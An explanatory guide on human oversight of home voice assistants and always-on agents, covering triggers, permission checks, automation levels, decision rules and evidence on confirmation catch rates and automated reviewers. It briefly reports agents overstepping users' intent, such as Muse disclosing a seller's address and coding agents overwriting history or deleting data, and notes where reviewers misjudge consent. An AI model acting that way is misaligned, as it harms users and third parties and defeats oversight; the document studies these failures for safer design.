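# Human oversight and stop controls for AI that acts through voice, context and routines

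## How AI acts without a button press, and where a person can intervene

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can decide what the system may do, find out what it is doing, and stop or correct it. On a phone or a computer, the screen provides much of this, because a person presses a button and sees the result. A growing number of household and personal products act without a button press. A kitchen speaker turns on the oven in response to a spoken request. A thermostat switches to a lower setting because motion sensors suggest that the house is empty. A front door locks at eleven because its owner saved a rule last winter and has not thought about it since.

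Such products are *low-visibility AI systems*, meaning that they act on speech, inferred context or a preset rule, often with no screen showing what they are doing. A *trigger* is whatever sets off one of their actions. A person can trigger an action by speaking to the device, usually after a *wake word*, the word or phrase that makes a listening device start treating speech as a request. The system can also infer from sensor readings, a phone's location, a calendar or incoming mail that an action is due, without anyone asking. A *routine* is a stored rule that runs one or more actions when its condition is met, such as a time of day or the opening of a door. Developers use the name "ambient agent" for software that reacts to a stream of events instead of waiting for a message. The name seems to go back to *UX for Agents, Part 2* (2024), a blog post by Harrison Chase, the head of the software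 company LangChain.

### Products in use in late 2026

In February 2025 Amazon began testing Alexa+, a version of its Alexa voice assistant that runs on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It opened Alexa+ to all US Prime subscribers on February 4, 2026, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026), and announced the Japanese launch on October 28. A Japanese account of that event, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), cites Amazon's figure of more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions by Alexa in Japan within a year. At that volume, one fault per million actions would mean about 2,600 faults a year in Japan.

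Google began putting Gemini for Home on its speakers and displays in October 2025. The older Google Assistant will disappear from those devices on August 2, 2027, according to Infobae's *Google Assistant desaparecerá de los altavoces de Google en 2027* (2026). Google plans to support its own speakers and displays dating back to 2016, with some limits on the oldest, according to KultureGeek's *Google Assistant va se couper sur les enceintes et écrans en 2027*. Many households will therefore move from memorized voice commands to a model that interprets free-form speech on devices they already own.

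Smart glasses with a camera, microphones and small speakers already answer spoken questions. Glasses with an agent that also acts for the wearer were still a plan in September 2026, when Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) listed AI glasses as "coming soon". Muse is an always-on personal agent, a program that uses a language model to pursue a person's goals from a computer in the cloud. Meta launched it in the US on September 8, 2026 (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026), and in the UK in November. OpenAI followed on September 29 with agents called dots, which can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. These agents run in a loop and can act while the user looks elsewhere, as Sataua explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026), an article about Muse giving a seller's address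 to a buyer without the seller's knowledge. Muse and dots both have an app with a screen, but nobody watches it while the agent works through the night, so during those hours the agent is no more visible than one on a device without a screen.

### An example household

In an invented household, Nora and Tomas live with their ten-year-old daughter, Ida, and Nora's father stays most weekends. They share a single assistant, which they talk to through two speakers without screens, one in the kitchen and one in the hall. It controls the lights, the thermostat, the oven and the front-door lock, orders groceries, and sends messages from the parents' accounts. It also receives motion sensor readings and the location of the parents' phones.

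Tomas has set up a "good night" routine that locks the front door, turns off the lights and the oven, and lowers the thermostat to 17 °C. It runs when someone says "good night" to the assistant, or at 11 p.m. if nobody has. BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* describes a similar routine that locks the door, turns off the living-room lights and lowers the thermostat at around 10 p.m. The owner creates it by telling Alexa+ about the habit.

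### One spoken request, step by step

Nora, with flour on her hands, says the wake word and then "get the oven ready for the lasagne". Seven steps follow before the oven is warm.

The first step is *wake-word detection*. A small program on the speaker repeatedly compares the most recent sound with the pattern of the wake word and starts recording a request when the match scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means Nora has to repeat herself less often, but it causes more false activations, in which the speaker starts to listen or act when nobody addressed it. She can prevent this step by switching off the microphone, or interrupt it by saying "never mind" if a light or tone shows her that recording has begun.

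On systems with *speaker recognition*, software then compares the voice with profiles that household members recorded earlier and returns the most likely match with a score. The match is an estimate rather than proof of identity, and Nora seldom learns the result unless the reply includes her name. To intervene at this step, the household has to act in advance, for instance by setting a rule that blocks any voice matching Ida's from controlling the oven.

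*Transcription* turns the sound into text, and the user may not notice an error at this point. In Android Authority's *I upgraded to Gemini for Google Home, but I almost regret it*, the reviewer asked a Google speaker how long to blanch broccoli before putting it in the air fryer. The transcript read "Air France". Gemini still gave general advice on blanching, and because the speaker had no display, the reviewer could not notice the mistake at the time. He would not have expected the old Assistant to answer at all. Newer assistants are more pleasant to use because they tolerate garbled input, but this removes a crude safeguard, since "sorry, I don't understand" at least revealed that something had gone wrong. A *read-back*, in which the system states what it understood, gives the person a chance to notice the error.

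The language model now *chooses an action and its details*. Older assistants depended on rigid commands, but newer ones fill in missing details. In an example from The Shortcut's *Your Google smart home speakers are getting Gemini starting today*, someone says "I'm about to cook dinner" and asks for the lights above the stove, and Gemini works out which bulbs to switch. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 on an Alexa+ feature, then in preview, that picks one of a washing machine's 30 cycles after a parent explains that a soccer jersey needs a deep clean in cold water. Nora named neither a temperature nor a heating mode, so the model settles on 180 °C with top and bottom heat and puts this into a structured instruction that specifies the device, function and values. The oven is still cold, so the settings can be corrected without any harm.

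The *permission check* compares the instruction with what the household allows. Nora may have a *standing permission*, a single approval that also covers later actions. Otherwise the action may need a *confirmation*, a question she must answer before it runs. The check belongs outside the model that chose the action, because a model that has misread a request is likely to judge the action by the same misreading. Meta says that in its product Muse, a second agent called the Sentinel runs separately on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. The Sentinel is also an AI agent and can make mistakes.

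*Execution* is handled by the *executor*, the ordinary software that carries out an action once the AI model has chosen it. According to Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, Alexa+ reaches devices and services through what Amazon calls "experts", groups of systems, programming interfaces and instructions for one type of task. How long Nora has to interrupt depends mostly on the device. An oven takes several minutes to heat, but a bolt turns in about a second, and she can't stop a text message once it is sent.

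The next stage is *feedback*. The message "The oven is heating to 180 degrees" lets Nora object that her recipe needs 160. The message is more reliable if it is based on a status report from the oven than if the system has only sent the command, because an oven that has lost its connection may never have started.

### What drops out when nobody speaks

The clock starts the routine at 11 p.m. without anyone saying "good night", so there is no wake word, no voice to compare and no transcript. Tomas chose the actions when he saved the rule, so the model doesn't choose anything. Saving the rule also gave standing permission, which the permission check finds. The system still carries out the actions and gives feedback, but the feedback may be a sentence from a speaker in an empty hall. If Tomas is outside with the garbage at eleven, the door still locks, because he set it up that way months ago.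 When Nora starts the same routine by voice, the system again detects a wake word, compares her voice and produces a transcript, but a single recognized phrase now sets off four actions.

When an assistant acts on inferred context, a guess replaces the same opening steps. Suppose both parents' phones have left the neighborhood and the motion sensors have registered nothing for an hour. The assistant infers that the house is empty, turns off the oven and locks the door. But Nora's father is asleep on the sofa, and his dinner is in the oven. The model has a larger role here because it has to determine whether to act at all before it selects an action.

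*When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful vocabulary for this kind of error. It separates the *scene*, which anyone could observe (people, objects, activity), from the *context*, which is what the situation means to the person in it. The same living room can be "my home" to one person and "someone else's" to another, so the right action differs. Sensors capture the scene, but the context has to come from another source, and sometimes the right choice is to do nothing. The paper states that its conceptual model still lacks empirical validation, so it supports the distinction but offers no proven way to detect what a situation means to someone.

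In both cases, nobody can say "never mind" because nobody knows the action has begun. The earliest barrier is the permission check, which works only if somebody filled in the rules beforehand.

### What a button press supplies

Nora could also have walked to the oven and turned the knob. Turning it would have provided five things at once, and each trigger provides a different subset of them.

| A button press supplies | Speech | Inferred context | Routine |
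|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate act | Usually kept, though a television can imitate it | Lost | Kept once, on the day somebody saved the rule |
| An identifiable person | As reliable as the voice match | A guess from phones and sensors | The author of the rule, who may be away or asleep |
| A chosen object | Named in words; the model fills the gaps | The model's choice | Kept, because the rule names it |
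| A known moment | Kept | Lost | Kept for a clock time, less so for a sensor condition |
| A visible result | Kept within sight or earshot | Often lost | Often lost |

Physical controls have weaknesses. Ida can turn the oven knob as well as her mother can, and a light switch keeps no record of who pressed it. But only someone standing at the oven can turn the knob, it controls only that oven, and the person who turns it is there to see the lamp come on.

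Speech, routines and inferred context leave different gaps, so they need different fixes. With speech, the system mainly needs help establishing who spoke and what they meant. A routine specifies what it acts on more clearly than the other two triggers, but it goes wrong when circumstances at the time it runs no longer resemble those its author had in mind. Inferred context provides nearly none of the information that a button press does, which is a good reason to limit the actions it can trigger. OpenAI applies such a limit to dots, at least in part. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), a dot without an assigned task does "proactive research" over read-only connections. The Indian Express adds that it cannot send messages, change what is in an app or operate a browser. Dots work mainly in chat windows and office software,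 so they show that an agent can be limited this way, but not how well the limit would work in a home with a voice assistant.

### Before, during and after an action

The remaining controls differ mainly in when they take effect. Permission and confirmation come before the action. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), every purchase needs the owner's approval, while for other tasks the owner may waive approval and choose how long the waiver lasts. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* notes that Muse also completes some tasks Meta considers "low-risk" without any approval. The custom rules for dots divide actions into those the agent may perform alone, those that need approval and those that stay blocked.

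An assistant may ask a question to get missing information or to get approval for an action. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) describes an email assistant that does both. It asks Chase whether he wants to attend a conference, because it cannot know, and it submits drafted emails for him to approve, edit or send back. It also notifies him of a document that awaits his signature, without acting on it. In Nora's kitchen, the assistant asks "What temperature?" to get a missing fact and "Shall I start the oven?" to get approval. If it asks only about the temperature, it has not obtained consent to anything else.

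A person can interrupt the AI while it is acting. A Muse user can watch the agent browse the web and take over at any point. Without a screen, the usual way to interrupt is to say "stop", which the system must detect, transcribe and interpret like any other spoken request. GoogleWatchBlog's *Smart Home* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google corrected a fault in which Gemini for Home answered "stop" by saying that nothing was playing, although the user wanted music or other media to stop. Some Alexa+ users have complained of lag and hearing problems, according to Engadget, and lag uses up the few seconds in which a stop would help. Agents that work in the background are even harder to interrupt, since nobody may be present to object.

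Notice, undo and the *audit trail* come after an action. The audit trail records what triggered each action, which permission it relied on, what was done and the result. Muse records past and planned actions and every permission the owner has approved. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*, OpenAI labels a dot's work as in progress, scheduled or completed. These labels help with notice but explain less about what caused an action. Undo by voice has the same weakness as "stop". The November update also fixed cases in which Gemini lost track of what "turn them back on" referred to, right after a command to turn off the living-room lights.

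How much oversight can wait until after the AI acts depends on the action. If the assistant wrongly switches off a lamp, Nora can switch it back on and nothing is lost. She can lock a door that the assistant wrongly unlocked, but she can't undo the hour it stood unlocked. She can cancel a grocery order until the shop packs it. She can't take back a message to the wrong person once that person has read it, so only a control that acts before sending can prevent the harm.

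## Decide which actions run silently, which are reported and which need a question

Nobody can review everything a home assistant does, and a family would soon stop using one that asked about every lamp. Someone therefore has to sort its actions beforehand. Some can run silently, recorded only in the audit trail. The assistant can report others after carrying them out, and it should ask for confirmation before the rest. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how likely a mistake is, and whether the person asked to confirm the action would notice the mistake.

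### List the actions and grade each one

The list should start from the commands that the executor can send, because product menu entries are too coarse. "Front door", for example, covers both locking and unlocking, which carry very different risks. Ordinary and extreme values also need separate entries. A thermostat setting of 17 °C is normal at night, but switching the heating off during a frost can burst a pipe.

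Reading belongs on the list, even though it changes nothing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, is allowed to read and search files without review. But in Nora's kitchen, reading a message aloud discloses it to everyone within earshot.

Two of Anthropic's other rules also apply in the home. Its system treats commands that disable logging or change the agent's own permissions as dangerous in themselves. The household equivalents are adding a voice profile, waiving a confirmation and erasing the history. The system also judges a chain of commands as one action. The "good night" routine likewise needs its own entry, because locking the door and turning off the lights are each harmless on most nights, but together they lock Tomas out in the dark while he is taking out the garbage.

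Each entry then gets four grades. The first is the size of the harm, judged by the worst outcome that could plausibly follow, which may be much worse than the usual one. The second is reversibility, meaning what someone can restore and what stays lost. The third is who would bear the harm, which is often not the person who gave the command. The fourth is how soon anyone would notice, because people can't undo a mistake until they know about it. The grades below are judgments about the invented household.

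| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Who bears it | When someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on or off | Slight, except on the stairs | Yes, at once | Whoever is in the room | Immediately, if anyone is there |
| Thermostat between 16 and 22 °C | Slight: discomfort, wasted energy | Yes, within an hour or so | Whoever is at home, above all Nora's father | After an hour or more |
| Oven off | A spoiled meal | Partly | Whoever was going to eat | At mealtime |
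| Oven on | Burns or a fire | The heat, yes; a fire, no | Everyone in the house | Late, if the kitchen is empty |
| Lock the front door | Someone shut out | Yes, if that person can reach the family | The person outside | On trying the door |
| Unlock the front door | Theft or an intruder | The bolt, yes; the time it stood open, no | Everyone in the house | Perhaps not until morning |
| Order groceries | Up to a few hundred dollars | Until the shop packs the order | The parents | On delivery, or on reading a notice |
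| Send a message | From embarrassment to a lasting quarrel | No, once someone reads it | Sender, recipient, people it mentions | When a reply arrives |
| Change a permission or voice profile | Opens the way to everything above | The setting, yes; its effects, not always | Everyone in the house | Perhaps never |

The assistant should use the column on who bears the harm when deciding whom to ask. If Nora approves a lower temperature from her office, she saves on heating but her father sits in the cold, so her approval can't replace his.

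Families will also want to set their own limits. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the degree of autonomy among five kinds of preference that an assistant should learn, with the example "Always ask before purchases over $50". A limit like this should apply to a week's total, or the assistant could place three orders of $40 without asking. The paper's training method uses 1,000 simulated people, and in a separate test with 34 human participants, satisfaction and trust rose as the assistant adapted. That supports learning when to speak and how much to say, but it doesn't show that an assistant can safely learn to stop asking before it unlocks a door, because people may be satisfied with a convenient habit until it fails.

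### Levels of automation

Engineers described the steps between full human control and full automation long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, lists ten such levels. At levels one to four, the system offers no help, offers every option, narrows the options to a few, or suggests one. At level five it acts once a person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. At level eight it acts but informs the person only on request, at level nine only when it judges this necessary, and at level ten it acts with no human involvement.

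A confirmation corresponds to level five and a report afterwards to level seven. A silent action recorded in the audit trail corresponds to level eight, since Tomas can look it up. Without the audit trail, the same action would be at level nine or ten. Level six is a *veto window*, a short announced delay in which the person can cancel before the action runs. If nobody answers, the bolt turns at the end of a veto window, whereas a confirmation leaves the door as it was. A veto window gives no more control than a report if nobody hears the announcement.

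A single automation level for a whole product hides differences between its functions, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, apply the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The assistant in the example can collect motion readings and infer on its own that the house is empty, but still need approval to turn the bolt. Parasuraman and his co-authors judge a design first by its effects on the person, including complacency and loss of skill, and only then by factors such as reliability.

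Under the FAA standard, automation should also go no further than suggesting a preferred option when a task involves more uncertainty and risk. In a home, acting on an inferred wish to unlock the front door is a good example of such a task, because the inference is uncertain and the possible harm is large.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with the agent. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* steps in only when the agent is stuck or faces a consequential action, and an *observer* can watch and use an emergency off switch. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to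 ask before each action.

The same label can mean different things on different scales. In the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares, "consultant" is the AI's role at level two of one and the user's role at level three of another. A written rule such as "ask before unlocking" is less ambiguous than "level three".

Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably recognize a consequential action. A graded list partly solves this problem in a home, where the devices are few and known. Ordinary software can look up "unlock" in the list without any judgment by the model. But the list can't cover every combination of actions or every situation, and it doesn't include a rule for choosing between acting and asking when the system is unsure what the person wants.

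### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed such a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He illustrated it with LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut could work hands-free. It asked aloud, listened for a reply such as "sure" or "go away", and withdrew if nobody answered.

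The rule compares expected utilities, which weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. G means that the person has a certain goal, and A means that the system takes the matching action. Horvitz writes the probability of the goal, given the evidence E, as p(G|E), shortened here to *g*. The sign ¬ means "not". Each of the four outcomes has a utility between 0 and 1.

Expected utility of acting = g × u(A,G) + (1 − g) × u(A,¬G)

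Expected utility of not acting = g × u(¬A,G) + (1 − g) × u(¬A,¬G)

The system should act when the first value is higher. Setting the two equal gives the threshold

g* = L / (L + B)

where L = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the loss from an unwanted action and B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is the benefit of a wanted one. If the loss is twice the benefit, the system needs to be at least two-thirds sure.

Suppose the assistant infers that the house is empty and considers lowering the thermostat. Lowering it when the family wants that scores 1, as does leaving it alone when they don't. Failing to lower it when they do wastes some energy and scores 0.6. Lowering it while Nora's father is on the sofa scores 0.2. These invented values give L = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and B = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the threshold is 0.8/1.2, or about 67%.

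Asking is a third option, usually a little worse than doing what the person wanted and much better than doing something unwanted. Suppose a question to Nora's phone has a utility of 0.9 if she wants the heating lowered and 0.85 if she doesn't. The single threshold then becomes two. The assistant should do nothing if the probability that she wants the heating lowered is below about 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 87%, and act if it is above 87%.

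These thresholds change with the circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, a user deep in concentration loses more from an unwanted action, so the system should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, so the threshold is lower. With more screen space, a needless action is also less annoying because it covers less of what the user is looking at. A speaker can't reduce the annoyance this way, because an unwanted announcement interrupts whatever people in the room are saying or hearing.

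The system can sometimes avoid the choice by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing. If an assistant can't tell whether the living room is empty, it can dim the lights rather than switch them off.

The rule's arithmetic is sound, but two of its inputs are hard to get. The first is *g*, which LookOut estimated with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. A home assistant has to estimate it from sensor readings, which describe what Jung and colleagues call the scene, but not what it means to the people in it. With Nora's father asleep and both phones away, the assistant could be wrong even if it was 95% sure.

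The second is the value of asking. Horvitz gives a question one utility if the person has the goal and another if they don't, which leaves out how often people answer wrongly. That mattered little in LookOut, where a mistaken "yes" produced a draft appointment that the user could still edit, but a mistaken "yes" to unlocking the door does real harm.

### What silence, a notice and a question cost

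A simple model can explicitly account for the person's attention. If a proposed action has probability *p* of being wrong and would do harm *H* if it were wrong and went through, running it silently has an expected harm of *pH*.

If the system reports an action afterwards, someone undoes a mistake in time with probability *u*, and the harm remains in the other 1 − *u* of cases. Every notice also takes a small amount of attention *n*, even when nothing went wrong. If the system asks before acting, the person stops a wrong proposal with probability *c*, the *catch rate*, and the rest get through. Every question also imposes a burden *q* in time and annoyance.

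For example, a grocery order might have these invented inputs: p = 1%, H = $200, n = $0.05, q = $0.50, u = 0.6 and c = 0.9.

| Treatment | Expected cost | Result per order |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | pH | $2.00 |
| Notice after acting | p(1 − u)H + n | $0.85 |
| Question before acting | p(1 − c)H + q | $0.70 |

Asking is cheapest here only because the catch rate, c, is high. A question costs less than silence when c exceeds q/(pH), which is 25% with these inputs. It costs less than a notice when c exceeds u + (q − n)/(pH), or 82.5%. An order that the parents can cancel for several hours is therefore a good candidate for a notice, unless they answer questions very carefully. For a message that someone reads at once, u is close to zero, and the notice costs $2.05, slightly more than silence, because it comes too late to prevent anything.

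The trigger changes *p*, the chance that the action is wrong, even when the action is the same. If one order in ten is wrong when the assistant infers that the family needs groceries, ordering silently costs $20 per order on average, ordering and reporting it costs $8.05, and asking first costs $2.50. A product that uses the same rule for spoken requests and inferences will ask too often after requests or too rarely after inferences.

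Expected costs can mislead because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same average. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $20,000 also costs $2.00 on average, yet few families would treat a kitchen fire like a wrong grocery order. The sum also combines losses that fall on different people, since Nora saves the 50 cents and her father may bear the harm. It is better to rule out unacceptable actions first and use the model for the rest. The model also omits the cost of a person refusing something they wanted, so designers should add that to *q* where it matters.

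### How often people catch a dangerous proposal

The value c = 0.9 describes an attentive person. The best recent measurement of people answering an AI agent's questions is much lower, though it comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) compares people with an *automated reviewer*, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

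Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where Claude Code asked for permission to run commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

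The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and let through only six that testers had blocked. By these figures, 110 commands got past both, and a person checking everything auto mode had allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

With c = 0.136, asking about the grocery order costs $2.23, while placing it silently costs $2.00. The household would put up with a question that gave it almost no protection.

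The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving without reading that grows as questions multiply. In the example, it raises the cost of asking from $2.16 to $2.40 per order. A needless question about a lamp therefore takes up the user's time and also makes the later question about the lock less effective.

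Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one command in a hundred were wrong. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of single requests. A plan shows where the work is going and arrives when the person is making a decision anyway. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. Still, the difference is a reason to ask Tomas once about the whole "good night" routine when he saves it, instead of asking about the door, the oven and the lights every night.

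Many programmers have turned off permission questions. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A design that relies on many questions may therefore lead users to turn them all off.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions are safe. The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have been less careful than an owner would be. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made them more careful. With 1,053 people, random variation accounts for only about two percentage points either way. The much larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to other people and other tasks.

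The FAA chapter, written two decades before Anthropic's work, also supports the broader finding. It cites laboratory studies in which people with other tasks to do became worse at monitoring automation in as little as 20 minutes, and it reports the decline in both experts and novices. It also describes a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people ignore, mistrust or switch off alarms that are usually false. A home assistant that is right 99% of the time creates the same conditions, since 99 of every 100 questions it asks deserve a "yes".

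No equivalent study of spoken confirmations seems to exist, and the catch rate in a home could be higher or lower. "Shall I unlock the front door?" is much easier to understand than a shell command, and a household assistant doesn't have to ask 50 questions in one sitting. But Nora can't reread a spoken question, and she may be answering it while a child talks to her and a pan is on the stove. The wording of the question will also affect the catch rate. A company that relies on confirmations should measure the rate with its own users.

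Assistants should still ask before some actions. With the other inputs unchanged, asking has a lower expected cost than acting silently once the harm exceeds about $370, even at a catch rate of 13.6%. But at that rate, asking leaves most of the expected harm in place. If a wrongly unlocked door costs $5,000 on average, the expected cost per action is $50 if the assistant acts silently and $43.70 if it asks first. Dangerous actions also need another barrier, such as a block on certain triggers or an automated reviewer.

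### The case for automated reviewers and the case against relying on them

An automated reviewer can check actions at any hour without tiring. It can also spare people the routine questions, so that they give more attention to the few that remain. Anthropic is already extending the idea beyond programming. On October 22, 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans.

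A home system could use ideas from auto mode's design. According to Anthropic's account, a fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons only about the flagged actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway it. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If someone says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the command. Nora's "turn off the heater" raises the same problem in a house with two heaters. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

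Anthropic also found that serious unintended harm was rarer with auto mode in real sessions. An AI model graded harm from 0 to 10 in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Harm of grade 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model did the grading.

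Anthropic's August article doesn't report how often the reviewer wrongly blocked commands in this experiment. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. The earlier account reports that an earlier version of the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

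The cause of those misses matters more for a home than the exact rate. In most of those Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. It treated "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the example household, a reviewer might treat "get the house ready for the night" as permission to lock the door while someone is still in the garden.

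Voice adds a problem that the coding tests didn't cover. A programmer types the instruction, so the automated reviewer reads the exact words, but a reviewer in a home system reads a transcript of speech. If the smart speaker transcribes Nora's "lock" as "unlock", the agent and the reviewer both get the wrong word, and the reviewer will find that the action matches the request. Inferred triggers are worse, because there may be no request to compare the action with. A reviewer that uses the same motion sensors as the agent will also repeat the agent's wrong guess.

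Nobody has shown that the 89% catch rate carries over to groceries. If it did, errors that slipped past the reviewer would cost only $0.22 per order. Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Whoever uses an automated reviewer should make its approvals visible, because a hidden approval leaves the owner believing that a person checked.

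On this evidence, an automated reviewer should be able to add restrictions, by blocking an action or turning a silent one into a question, but not remove them. It should not waive a question that the household's list requires, because it is known to be weak at judging consent, and a person can give or refuse consent with one word.

### A starting point for the example household

The table below applies the grades, the cost model and the evidence on attention to the family's assistant. These choices are judgment calls, and a family with a toddler or a second front door would make different ones.

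| Action | Spoken request | Inferred context | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Silent | Silent, dimming first | Silent |
| Thermostat between 16 and 22 °C | Silent | Report to the parents and on the speakers | Silent |
| Oven off | Report | Veto window | Veto window |
| Oven on | Report | Blocked | Question |
| Lock the front door | Report | Veto window | Veto window |
| Unlock the front door | Question | Blocked | Blocked |
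| Order groceries | Report up to $50 a week, question above that | Suggest a list | Report up to $50 a week, question above that |
| Send a message | Question | Draft only | Question |
| Change a permission or voice profile | Question to a parent | Blocked | Blocked |

The oven shows why one device needs several rules. When Nora asks the assistant to turn it on, the assistant only needs to report that it has done so, because she is in the kitchen and has several minutes to correct the temperature. The assistant may never turn the oven on on the basis of an inference, since a mistake could leave it heating in an empty house. If the assistant infers that the oven should be off, it announces on the speakers and both phones that it is about to turn it off, and goes ahead if nobody objects, because a wrong guess would ruin a dinner but a forgotten oven can cause a fire.

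Most of the remaining questions concern messages, larger orders and the front door. If the parents send ten messages a day by voice, they have to answer ten questions about messages alone, and they may become so used to saying "yes" that they also say it without thinking when asked about the lock. They could instead dictate most messages on a phone, where they can read them before sending, and keep spoken questions for actions they seldom request.

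## Check that a command was meant and who gave it

The table for Nora and Tomas's house has more lenient rules for spoken requests than for inferred ones, because a person who asks for something probably wants it. That reasoning fails if nobody addressed the assistant. The microphone that picks up Nora's voice also picks up television dialogue and anything Ida says. Before the permission check relies on a spoken request, the system needs evidence that someone meant the words as a command and was entitled to give it.

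### How a wake-word detector decides

*Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes a wake-word detector built from an existing speech recognition model, which converts sound into a long list of numbers. The detector averages the lists from 40 recordings of people saying the wake word and scores each new sound by how closely its list matches that average. It scores the latest 1.5 seconds of sound every tenth of a second, or 36,000 times an hour, so even one false match in 100,000 comparisons would wake the device about once every three hours.

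Raising the activation threshold reduces false activations but causes more missed requests, because the scores for real requests and other speech overlap. Nora calling from the hall with the kitchen fan running may score lower than a newsreader who says something that sounds like the wake word.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, found the wake thresholds set in a first-generation Amazon Echo. It normally woke only at scores above 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while it played music or carried a call, presumably because its own sound makes a person harder to hear.

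The right activation threshold depends on whether a false activation or a missed command does more harm. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a small wearable whose developers prioritized avoiding false activations, since a user can simply repeat a missed request. That reasoning works for a request for light but much less well for "stop", because the action continues while the person repeats the word. "Stop" should therefore have its own, lower threshold.

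Many products check the wake word a second time with a larger model in the cloud. In Schönherr's tests, about half of the sounds that wrongly activated the speakers also passed this second check, though for Microsoft's Cortana only 8 of 197 did. The Echo had to upload a second or two of sound before the cloud model could reject it, so a cloud check can prevent an unwanted action without preventing a recording.

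### How often speakers wake by mistake

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to smart speakers, twice in the US and twice in the UK. They filmed the speakers' lights, recorded network traffic and checked the cloud logs. They excluded cases where a character had said the wake word. Averaged over all the shows, the worst devices woke by mistake 0.40 times an hour. The highest rate for a single show was 0.95 an hour, from a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Most false activations were short, but on Apple's HomePod one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to record part of a private conversation.

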